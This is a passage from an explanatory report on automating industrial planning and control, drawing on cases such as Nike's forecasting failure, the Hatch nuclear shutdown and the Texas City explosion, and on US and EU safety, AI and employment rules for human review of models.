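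Nike and i2 disagreed about the cause. Executives at i2 blamed the way Nike had customised the software, and a spokeswoman said the problems were over. Nike later said, in CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, that the software was slow, had bugs and didn't connect well with other systems, and that its planners had too little training before the software went live. The two accounts overlap, because poor connections and untrained planners are partly faults of the installation. Bugs and slowness are harder to blame on Nike, unless its customisation caused them.

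The dates don't fit together well either. Nike told CIO that it had fixed everything by the autumn of 2000, but a week after the profit warning, the trade publication eWeek reported that Nike expected the repair to take another six to nine months. Perhaps Nike had fixed the software by the autumn but was still dealing with shoes it had ordered earlier. American demand for shoes was also disappointing at the time, and Nike had a motive to blame a computer system for weak sales, just as i2 had a motive to blame its customer. Nobody has published a study comparing the software's forecasts with those the old method would have made, so how much of the loss the software caused is unknown.

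Nike's remark about training also weakens this case as evidence against automatic action. If untrained planners were part of the problem, people were working with the forecasts and failed to correct them.

### Checking a forecast before ordering shoes

Suppose customers want 100,000 pairs of each of two shoes, but the software forecasts 150,000 pairs of the first and 50,000 of the second. The total is right, so a manager who reviews only the total would approve the plan. But if the company follows this forecast, it loses a quarter of its possible sales because it runs out of the second shoe, and it has 50,000 unsold pairs of the first. Nike had shortages and surpluses at the same time, so checking the total could easily have missed its problem too.

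A better check compares each shoe's forecast with its sales last season and sends the forecast to a planner if the two differ by more than, say, 30%. In the example, the check would hold both orders for a planner if each shoe had sold about 100,000 pairs the season before. It doesn't work for new designs, which have no past sales and whose demand is probably the hardest to forecast.

One virtual test is to run the old and new systems side by side for a season, with only the old one placing orders. The results are easier to judge than for the late batch, because customers mostly want the same shoes whichever system made the forecast, so the same sales figures can be used to judge both. But sales can understate demand when a shoe sells out. If shops sold all 50,000 pairs they had, the sales record shows 50,000 even if twice as many people wanted the shoe, and a system that forecast too little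 will look accurate.

The test is worth running because the delay is so long. If factories need orders six months ahead and the company orders weekly, it will have placed 26 rounds of orders before the first wrong shoes reach a shop. By then, rubber and fabric suppliers may also have reacted with even larger swings in their own orders, as in the bullwhip effect.

Nike recovered, and Baseline reports that in a later quarter its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, was 43.0%, up from 41.4% a year before. The finance chief attributed three quarters of that improvement, or 1.2 percentage points, to a tighter supply chain and cleaner stocks. The recovery suggests that Nike's mistake was in how it introduced computer planning, not in the decision to use it, though it doesn't show that the original forecasts were right.

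### A monitoring computer that could change the plant

*Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) describes an incident on 7 March 2008 at Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant, near Baxley, Georgia. An engineer from Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, installed an update on a computer in the business network. The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronize the data on the two systems. The case involved no forecast, and nobody intended to change the process.

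When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the nuclear fuel and shut the reactor down. The unit was offline for 48 hours.

The business computer could change the plant's data over a two-way connection, even though it looked like part of a digital shadow. So a company can have a closed loop without having decided to build one. To find it, somebody has to check what each program can write to, because a diagram of what the programs are supposed to do won't show it.

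Southern Company's spokeswoman said its technicians already knew that some business and control computers had full two-way communication. They had found this while looking for security weaknesses and had not yet corrected it. The engineer who installed the update didn't know that the software would synchronise the two systems, or that restarting one would reset the other. A second specialist from the control side might have recognised the danger, which is a good reason to double-check changes to industrial networks, as Lindfors describes. The check would have worked only if the reviewer had known about the link. A supervisor who confirmed only that this was the right update for the right computer would have approved it.

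A virtual test could have caught the fault more reliably, but only if engineers had connected copies of both computers as in the plant and restarted one of them. Testing the updated program by itself would have shown nothing wrong. After the shutdown, the plant's engineers physically removed the network connections between the affected servers. This is a better remedy than a test or a reviewer because it also stops unforeseen faults from spreading between those servers.

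### Why the shutdown was the right response

The safety systems were wrong about the water, but they worked as designed. Missing data can mean that a computer has restarted or that a pipe has burst and destroyed the sensor. A protective system that waits until the cause is known may act too late.

Joe Weiss, a control-systems consultant, told Krebs that an unplanned shutdown costs a utility about $1 million a day in replacement power, so this one probably cost around $2 million. If failing to respond to a real loss of cooling water would cost $10 billion (an invented figure), shutting down is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real loss is above 1 in 5,000 ($2 million divided by $10 billion). Nobody looking at a screen with missing water readings could be sure within seconds that the chance was lower than that.

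Needless shutdowns cost money and also carry a safety risk. Weiss points out that each one puts demands on the safety systems, and something could go wrong while they respond. A plant with many false alarms therefore has a reason to fix their causes. Requiring a person to approve each shutdown would remove the protection along with the false alarms.

### Losing the means to intervene

People can take over from an automatic system only if their own controls still work. In August 2006, heavy traffic on an internal network locked up the controllers of two pumps that circulate water through the Unit 3 reactor at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the unit had to be shut down manually. Operators could do this because the shutdown did not depend on the pump controllers.

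Krebs reports that in June 1999 a computer failure locked out the control room of a fuel pipeline near Bellingham, Washington State, just before the pipeline ruptured, so technicians couldn't relieve the pressure. Two children and an 18-year-old died, and eight other people were injured. The pipeline had human supervisors, but they depended on the computer that had failed. A virtual test of a supervised system should therefore include the operator's screen freezing, and the plant needs a way to reach a safe state without that screen.

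### Overfilling a tower at Texas City

The worst of these failures happened under manual control. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs it from interviews, instrument tests and more than 30,000 documents. On 23 March 2005, after a month of maintenance, operators at the Texas City refinery restarted a tower that separates light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. The start-up procedure required them to send liquid from the bottom of the tower to storage. But an operator had closed the valve on that line, and they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours while none came out.

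The tower was 52 metres tall, but the level transmitter covered only a stretch of 1.5 metres near the bottom.

| Height in the tower | Reading | What it marked |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 m | 72% | First high-level alarm |
| 2.4 m | 78% | Second high-level alarm, which never sounded; also the level on the operators' screen at 1:04 p.m. |
| 2.7 m | 100% | Highest level the transmitter could show |
| 48 m | None | Actual level at 1:04 p.m. |
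| 52 m | None | Top of the tower |

Worse, the reading fell while the tower filled. The investigators calculated how the transmitter's reading depended on the liquid's density once the liquid had covered the transmitter. The operators were heating the liquid, which made it less dense, so the reading could fall even as the level rose.

The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top and ran down to the relief valves, where the pressure roughly tripled. The valves opened for six minutes and sent the liquid into a drum that was too small to hold it. The liquid then shot out of a 34-metre stack, evaporated and formed a cloud, which an idling diesel truck probably ignited at 1:20 p.m. The 15 people who died were contractors working in and around temporary trailers, the nearest of which was 37 metres from the drum. Another 180 people were injured, and financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

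### The sum nobody saw

A running total of the liquid going in and out would have shown that the level reading was false. Each metre of the tower's height held about 11 cubic metres of liquid. Assuming the feed ran at half of the unit's maximum, the level would have risen by about 13 metres an hour. The liquid would have passed the top of the transmitter's range in about 12 minutes, and after an hour the gap between the total and the reading of 2.4 metres would have been too large for any plausible measuring error to explain.

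The operators could have done this sum, but it was unnecessarily hard because the board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, had a screen that showed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it. A computer could have done the sum every second, but it would still have needed the right instructions for using the result. An estimator that gives more weight to the level transmitter than to the flow meters would correct itself back towards the false reading, like the twin of the timber kiln with the drifting sensor. If the gap between the calculated and measured levels keeps growing, it should set off an alarm.

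The written procedure was right about the valve, but the operators departed from it, so a virtual test of the procedure wouldn't have prevented the accident. Such a test shows only what happens when people follow the plan, so engineers also have to simulate deviations such as a closed valve or a false level reading. Operators could have practised the same situations, but the refinery had no simulator available for them. Start-ups are the kind of rare, difficult task that Bainbridge thought automation would leave to people who were out of practice.

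### Tired operators and missing reviewers

BP's own report emphasised the people in the unit and argued, according to EHS Today's article *BP*, that staff who knew of the trouble in the tower could have prevented many injuries by warning the workers nearby. That may well be true. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also examined conditions before the accident and found that the operators were probably exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight. BP had no rule about what one shift must tell the next, and supervisors and operators communicated important information about the start-up poorly.

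Several human checks existed only on paper. BP's safety guidelines called for supervisors and technically trained staff during a start-up, and a staffing study had recommended a second board operator for every start-up of this unit, but neither was there. Managers also had a policy of clearing people who weren't needed from the area but didn't carry it out effectively. The investigators found that staff at the refinery often signed off safety requirements that nobody had met, so adding another approval would not ensure that anyone met them.

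Even the false reading of 78% should have looked wrong to a reviewer, since it was above the first alarm's threshold of 72%. But the tower's level had also been high in most earlier start-ups of the unit at Texas City, and this had gone uncorrected for years, so a high reading may have looked normal. This weakens the usual argument for human review, which is that people notice when something is out of the ordinary.

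### Whether automatic control would have done better

The outlet valve had an automatic mode that adjusted it to hold the level in the tower constant. If the setpoint had been 50%, the valve would have opened at any reading above that, and the screen still showed 78% shortly before the explosion. So a simple controller with the same bad transmitter would probably have let some liquid out, because the reading was wrong but still above the setpoint. If the false reading had dropped below 50%, the same controller would have closed the valve.

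An automatic feed cut-off is the more dependable safeguard, but only if its sensor works. The tower had no cut-off, and one that BP had wired to the second high-level alarm would have failed with it. Before the start-up, staff had also reported faults in the level transmitter and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye. If the alarm, transmitter and sight glass each failed independently on 5% of start-ups, all three would fail together once in 8,000 start-ups. But the failures probably weren't independent. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes a maintenance programme so deficient that equipment ran until it failed, which would have made all three devices more likely to fail. A separate protective system is much less useful if its sensors depend on the same poor maintenance.

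The automatic relief valves opened and relieved the pressure in the tower, but they discharged flammable liquid to a stack that had no flare, the burner that refineries use to destroy such releases. The failure goes back to decisions that managers had time to consider. In 1997 the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment, although its own standards called for something like a flare. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the system to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. People also chose where to put the trailers.

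People had years to make these restructuring decisions and had been warned, but under pressure to cut costs they still got them wrong. A model might not have selected the flare either, especially if someone had set it to minimise spending. But the case is a reason not to assume that human control is safe by default, whether for fast decisions such as operating a valve or slow ones such as planning investment.

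### How much the published cases leave out

Case reports like these are a poor basis for comparing people with automatic systems, because they leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. Suppose that in some industry software makes a million setpoint changes a year and ten of them cause a serious loss, while managers make 200 large investment decisions and two of them cause a serious loss. Newspapers could report ten failures of automation and only two of management, although the software failed once in 100,000 changes and the managers once in 100 decisions. Even these rates aren't a fair comparison, because changing setpoints and choosing investments are different tasks.

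Prevented failures are just as hard to count. If a model makes 100 bad proposals and a reviewer stops 60, the plant has 40 failures. A plant with no reviewer and a better model that makes only 40 bad proposals also has 40 failures. Someone reading only the accident reports couldn't tell that the first plant should keep its reviewer while the second may not need one.

Which failures become public depends largely on who has to report them. Weiss told Krebs that the American nuclear regulator documents all unusual events. He said other kinds of plant don't make theirs public, but he expected that they had had similar ones. In the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear facilities vulnerable to hacks, report finds*, researchers at Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggest treating the nuclear industry's own known incidents as the visible part of a much more serious problem. Their suspicion is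 sensible, but it rests on an analogy with other industries rather than a count of incidents. The same article says that the pump failure at Browns Ferry nearly caused a meltdown, which is far more dramatic than Krebs's account and a reason to be careful about relying on retellings.

A register can correct some of this by including small events. RISI's *Online Incident Database*, a collection of incidents in industrial control systems, lists the Hatch shutdown alongside much less famous ones in food and drink plants. The British cases include wrong code that shut down a plant in 1997, a new communications line that disrupted a network the same year, and a supplier's software patch that crashed a control system in 2005. In each case, as at Hatch, a change to the computer system caused trouble at the plant. Tests on a copy of the system have a good chance of catching such failures. But a register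 built from whatever cases come to light still can't show how many patches were installed without trouble.

All of these failures predate the learning controllers at Google and Liveline. The cases are still partly relevant, because false readings, unexpected data links and slow feedback can upset a learning controller as easily as an older one. But a controller that has learned the wrong response from its own records could fail in ways that none of these cases illustrates.

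A plant's own records are usually the best evidence of how often things nearly go wrong. At Texas City, investigators reviewed electronic data from five years of earlier start-ups and found that flammable material had escaped from the same stack in eight serious releases in the years before the explosion. Neither Amoco nor BP had investigated those releases or the high levels in the tower.

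## What safety rules and employment law require

Safety rules are meant to make companies act on warnings like the earlier releases at Texas City. They record what engineers, regulators and legislators concluded from such cases, usually without the measurements behind those conclusions. Some are binding and others are advisory. None of the main rules bans closed loops in general, but several make people responsible for the limits within which a model may act.

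### Voluntary advice from nine agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the official text that deals most directly with AI in industrial plants. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote it with seven other agencies. They advise operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI may respond too slowly. They recommend testing AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems outside production, and last in the working plant. They also advise operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

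This guidance is voluntary, and "limit" still allows some use. Where AI changes control logic by itself, the agencies recommend points at which a person steps in, triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state. For example, software could adjust a reactor's setpoint freely between 78 and 82 °C but wait for an operator whenever two thermometers disagree by more than a degree. If the AI only gives advice, its recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes.

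The advice on networks is harder to combine with a closed loop. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer that plants send data out to the AI without giving it lasting access back in. A one-way link would have prevented the Hatch shutdown, and it suits a digital shadow, but a digital twin must send commands back to the plant. Running the model inside the plant's own network would avoid some of the risk, but the model could still send a bad command.

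The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. That leaves plenty of time for a person to approve the repair, so the example doesn't address the harder case, where there is little time for approval. The agencies also give no accident rates or trial results to support the limit on active control. Their guidance mainly concerns machine learning, language models and AI agents, so a refinery has little reason to read it as a warning against the conventional predictive controllers it has run for decades.

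### A protective system that the model can't disable

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. It isn't a law, but following it is a common way for US employers to show that their protective systems meet a legal requirement. The process-safety rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), requires them to document that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices".

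Engineers start with a hazard and a target for how rarely it may cause an accident. Suppose the ordinary controls let a reactor overheat dangerously once in ten years, and the company will accept at most one explosion in 5,000 years. The reactor would overheat 500 times in that period, so the protective system may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. The standard groups such targets into safety integrity levels, and this one belongs to level 2, which runs from one failure in 100 to one in 1,000. Engineers then design a protective system that meets the target, such as a thermometer, a logic unit and a valve that stops the feed, and test it before start-up and at set intervals afterwards.

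The same calculation shows why this equipment is kept separate from ordinary control. Suppose both systems share one thermometer, and once in 50 years it sticks at 80 °C while the reactor is heating. The controller adds no cooling and the protective system doesn't trip. That fault alone would cause an explosion every 50 years, 100 times the accepted rate. The standard therefore requires enough separation that a fault in ordinary control can't disable the protection. The two systems may share some parts, but those parts must meet the requirements for safety equipment, which would be very hard for a model that retrains every week.

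The quality of the model still matters when there is a separate protective system. If a new model lets the reactor overheat every two years instead of every ten, the same protection allows an explosion every 1,000 years, which is five times too often. Engineers have to redo the calculation before the model takes over, and afterwards they should compare how often the protective system actually trips with the rate they assumed.

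These targets also help explain the agencies' view of language models. Showing that something fails less than once in 500 attempts takes about 1,500 faultless trials. GPT-6 Astra completed 24 sessions without a fault in Grumbach and Görlitz's test, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 12%. This doesn't count against using the model for scheduling, where a planner can correct a mistake the same day.

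### Which changes need a review

The US rule comes from *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). OSHA, the workplace safety agency, issued it because toxic releases, fires and explosions continued to endanger workers. The rule is binding, but only for processes with enough dangerous material. For most flammable gases and liquids, that means at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) in one place, which refineries easily exceed but most machine shops don't.

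Management of change is the part that matters most for a model. Before a company changes chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, it must consider the technical basis of the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. The company must then inform and train the affected workers before the process restarts. If the change is significant enough to alter the plant's recorded safety information, such as its safe temperature limits, the company must also carry out a safety review before start-up.

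The exception is a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Swapping a worn valve for another of the same specification needs no review. A valve that opens twice as fast needs review if the specification covers speed. If it doesn't, the faster valve counts as a replacement in kind, even though it could make a well-tuned control loop oscillate. The exception is therefore reliable only if the specification is complete, which becomes a serious problem when the part is a model.

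### Setpoints and retrained models

Under the non-mandatory guidance printed with the rule, operators have "the flexibility to maintain safe operation within the established parameters", but operating outside them requires a review. The guidance was clearly meant for people at a control panel, but the same reasoning applies to software. If a company has approved a range of 75 to 85 °C, an automatic change from 80 to 82 °C probably needs no new review.

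However, the same guidance lists revisions to computer programs and changes in operating conditions to improve yield among the changes that need management. The most sensible reading is probably that a company reviews the decision to let a model control the setpoint and any later change to the range or the program, but not each adjustment the model makes.

| Change at the reactor | Probable treatment under the US rule |
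|---|---|
| A new valve of the same specification | No review, because it is a replacement in kind |
| The software moves the setpoint from 80 to 82 °C, within the approved range | No new review |
| The software gets control of the setpoint for the first time | Review |
| The company widens the range to 75–90 °C | Review |
| Engineers retrain the model, with the same inputs, outputs and limits | Unsettled, so at least a checklist |
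| The model gets a new objective or controls another valve | Full review |

Before the first handover, reviewers have to check combinations of limits as well as each approved range. Suppose the limits are 75 to 85 °C and 5 to 10 tonnes of feed an hour, and the cooling system can handle either maximum but not both together. Operators may not have noticed this because they never ran the process at both maximums. An optimiser may do so on its first day, because the most profitable point often lies where several limits meet. A virtual test is a good way to check these combinations.

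The hardest case is a retrained model, which a company could call a replacement in kind if it predicts as accurately as the old one. However, the neural networks in the vinyl acetate study predicted about equally well but chose very different setpoints. A useful specification would therefore have to cover the model's decisions as well as its accuracy. It could test which setpoints the model chooses in 200 standard situations, how large its largest move is, and what it does when a sensor fails. A retrained model that passed all of these tests would be much closer to a replacement in kind, such as a new valve of the same type.

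The guidance permits a checklist for minor, well-understood changes. For complex changes, it suggests a hazard evaluation and approval from operations, maintenance and safety staff. So a company could do one full review of its retraining procedure, then use a checklist for each new version of the model. This is an interpretation, because the rule dates from 1992 and doesn't mention software that learns.

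Temporary changes need a review too. According to the eCFR, they have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless somebody sets and monitors a time limit. A company that widens a model's limits for a week during a supply disruption should therefore decide when to restore the old limits.

### European rules on machines and AI

In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning among the machines and parts that an independent body must assess before sale. This could cover a vision system that stops a robot when someone comes near. It doesn't cover a model that only saves energy, because such a model doesn't ensure a safety function.

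The Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), which sells testing and certification, expects the term to apply much more broadly than many engineers assume. It is difficult to say whether it covers a model that learned from data before delivery but never changes afterwards.

People who modify machinery will have to assess the risk (Baker McKenzie, 2025). A change made after delivery is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a hazard, or increases a risk, enough to require new protective measures. Retraining that the manufacturer planned for would usually not count. A factory that connects its own optimiser to a robot and makes the robot move faster near people could be making a substantial modification, and would then take on the manufacturer's legal duties for the modified machine.

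The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) narrowed that group. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Under the final text, which the EU published in July 2026, systems used solely for performance optimisation, automation or other purposes unrelated to safety don't count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

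The definition therefore excludes a scheduler that wastes gas by heating an empty furnace, but it may cover an optimiser that controls the cooling of a reactor, whatever its supplier calls it. The definition doesn't settle whether the optimiser is still covered if a separate protective system would shut the reactor down in time. The supplier could argue that the optimiser can then only cause lost production, and a regulator could answer that protective systems sometimes fail.

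| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, including critical infrastructure and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as lifts, and matching requirements for machinery |

The amendments moved the AI requirements for machinery out of the AI Act. This was contentious until late in the process, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, Germany's commission on occupational safety standards. The European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. Until specific standards exist, manufacturers may use the standards for the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

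The requirements that the Commission must carry over include human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand them, disregard their output and stop them. Supervision can satisfy this, because the article doesn't require people to approve every action. The Commission doesn't have to carry over Article 26, which requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Other workplace safety law may fill part of that gap for machinery.

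If a system is already on the market before the high-risk rules apply, the rules cover it only after a significant change in its design, unless it is intended for public authorities. This gives companies a reason to install systems early and to argue that retraining isn't a change in design.

The dates have also been in dispute. Industry associations asked to postpone the independent assessment of learning safety components until at least 24 months after the Commission finishes its guide to the topic, but ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed any delay. Manufacturers also asked for more time on cybersecurity in CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) because they didn't expect the standards before late 2026. In August 2026, EUROGIP still gave January 2027 as the starting date for the Regulation.

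### When a schedule manages people

SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes employment on the list for December 2027. The category covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, or assigns tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. Moving a batch to machine B isn't covered, but the production line system that Fu and colleagues designed might be, because it detects a slow worker and gives some of that worker's tasks to someone else. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

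Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, a works council elected by a site's employees must agree to technical equipment that can monitor their behaviour or performance. It must also agree to temporary overtime, so if a late batch would keep a crew past the end of its shift, the software can't schedule the extra hour without the council's agreement.

The employer and the works council can sign a standing agreement that permits, for example, up to two extra hours a week for volunteers. The software can then plan schedules automatically within that limit, and the employer doesn't need to consult the works council about every batch.

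### Why restructuring takes a negotiation

*Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, by the American employment law firm Fisher Phillips, compares management of change with planning for the unexpected effects of mergers, layoffs and restructurings on morale, productivity and quality. European employment law makes some of that planning compulsory. A 2002 EU directive requires larger employers to inform and consult employees' representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially, and a 1998 directive requires consultation before collective redundancies.

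Germany's version is in sections 111 to 113 of the Works Constitution Act. It applies when a company that normally has more than 20 employees with voting rights plans a change that could seriously disadvantage a large part of its workforce. Such changes can include closing or moving a major part of a site, fundamentally changing its equipment, or introducing fundamentally new production methods. Replacing most of a plant's planners with a closed loop could therefore require consultation even if no machines are moved.

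Suppose a model recommends closing one line at a factory with 200 workers and moving its production elsewhere, which would eliminate 40 jobs. The employer has to inform the works council fully while the plan can still change. The two sides then negotiate whether, when and how to carry it out. If they can't agree, either can call in a conciliation board with an equal number of members from each side and a neutral chair. The employer and the works council also negotiate a social plan, which usually includes severance pay.

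Neither the works council nor the conciliation board can block the closure. However, the board can normally impose a social plan, and an employer that goes ahead without seriously trying to reach an agreement on the closure itself may owe compensation to workers who lose their jobs. The employer still makes the decision, but it has to explain the plan and negotiate before carrying it out. It can use the forecast as part of the explanation, but it has to negotiate however accurate the forecast is.

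This procedure may take months, but it can also improve the plan. For example, workers may know that the line due to close makes a spare part another line needs, and that the model leaves this out. But the law gives workers a say because the decision affects their livelihoods, so employers would have to consult them even if the forecast were perfect.

### When a signature is only a formality

People can sign off any of these procedures without checking. The US process-safety rule covered Texas City, yet staff there often signed off requirements that nobody had met. Automation could make this worse. With about 50 retrained models a week, as in the Liveline example, even a 15-minute checklist for each would take more than twelve hours.

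The US rule's main safeguard against meaningless signatures is an audit at least every three years. Under the guidance, an impartial auditor should interview staff at all levels and compare what they do with what the documents require. This can expose a meaningless signature, but possibly long after it was given. A plant that approved 50 new model versions a week would approve 7,800 in three years, so it would need to check a sample of them much more often.

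The AI Act addresses the problem more directly by requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Awareness may not be enough, because explanations and confidence levels did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together in the 2024 analysis of experiments. For some systems that identify people biometrically, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such requirement for industrial control.

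CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training operators to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses, for instance by feeling whether a bearing is hot. The agencies also want plants to log an AI system's decisions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from an operator's decisions.

Unlike most reviewers, German works councils can make a careless decision expensive for the employer. When they have to assess AI, they can also bring in an expert at the employer's cost. A shift engineer who signs change forms for the manager who wants the change can do neither.

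None of these rules requires a plant to measure how many bad changes its reviewers stop. An auditor could measure this by submitting 20 change requests, each with a known fault, and withdrawing the approved ones before anyone carries them out. If the reviewers stopped only three, the company would have to change how they review requests instead of requiring another signature.
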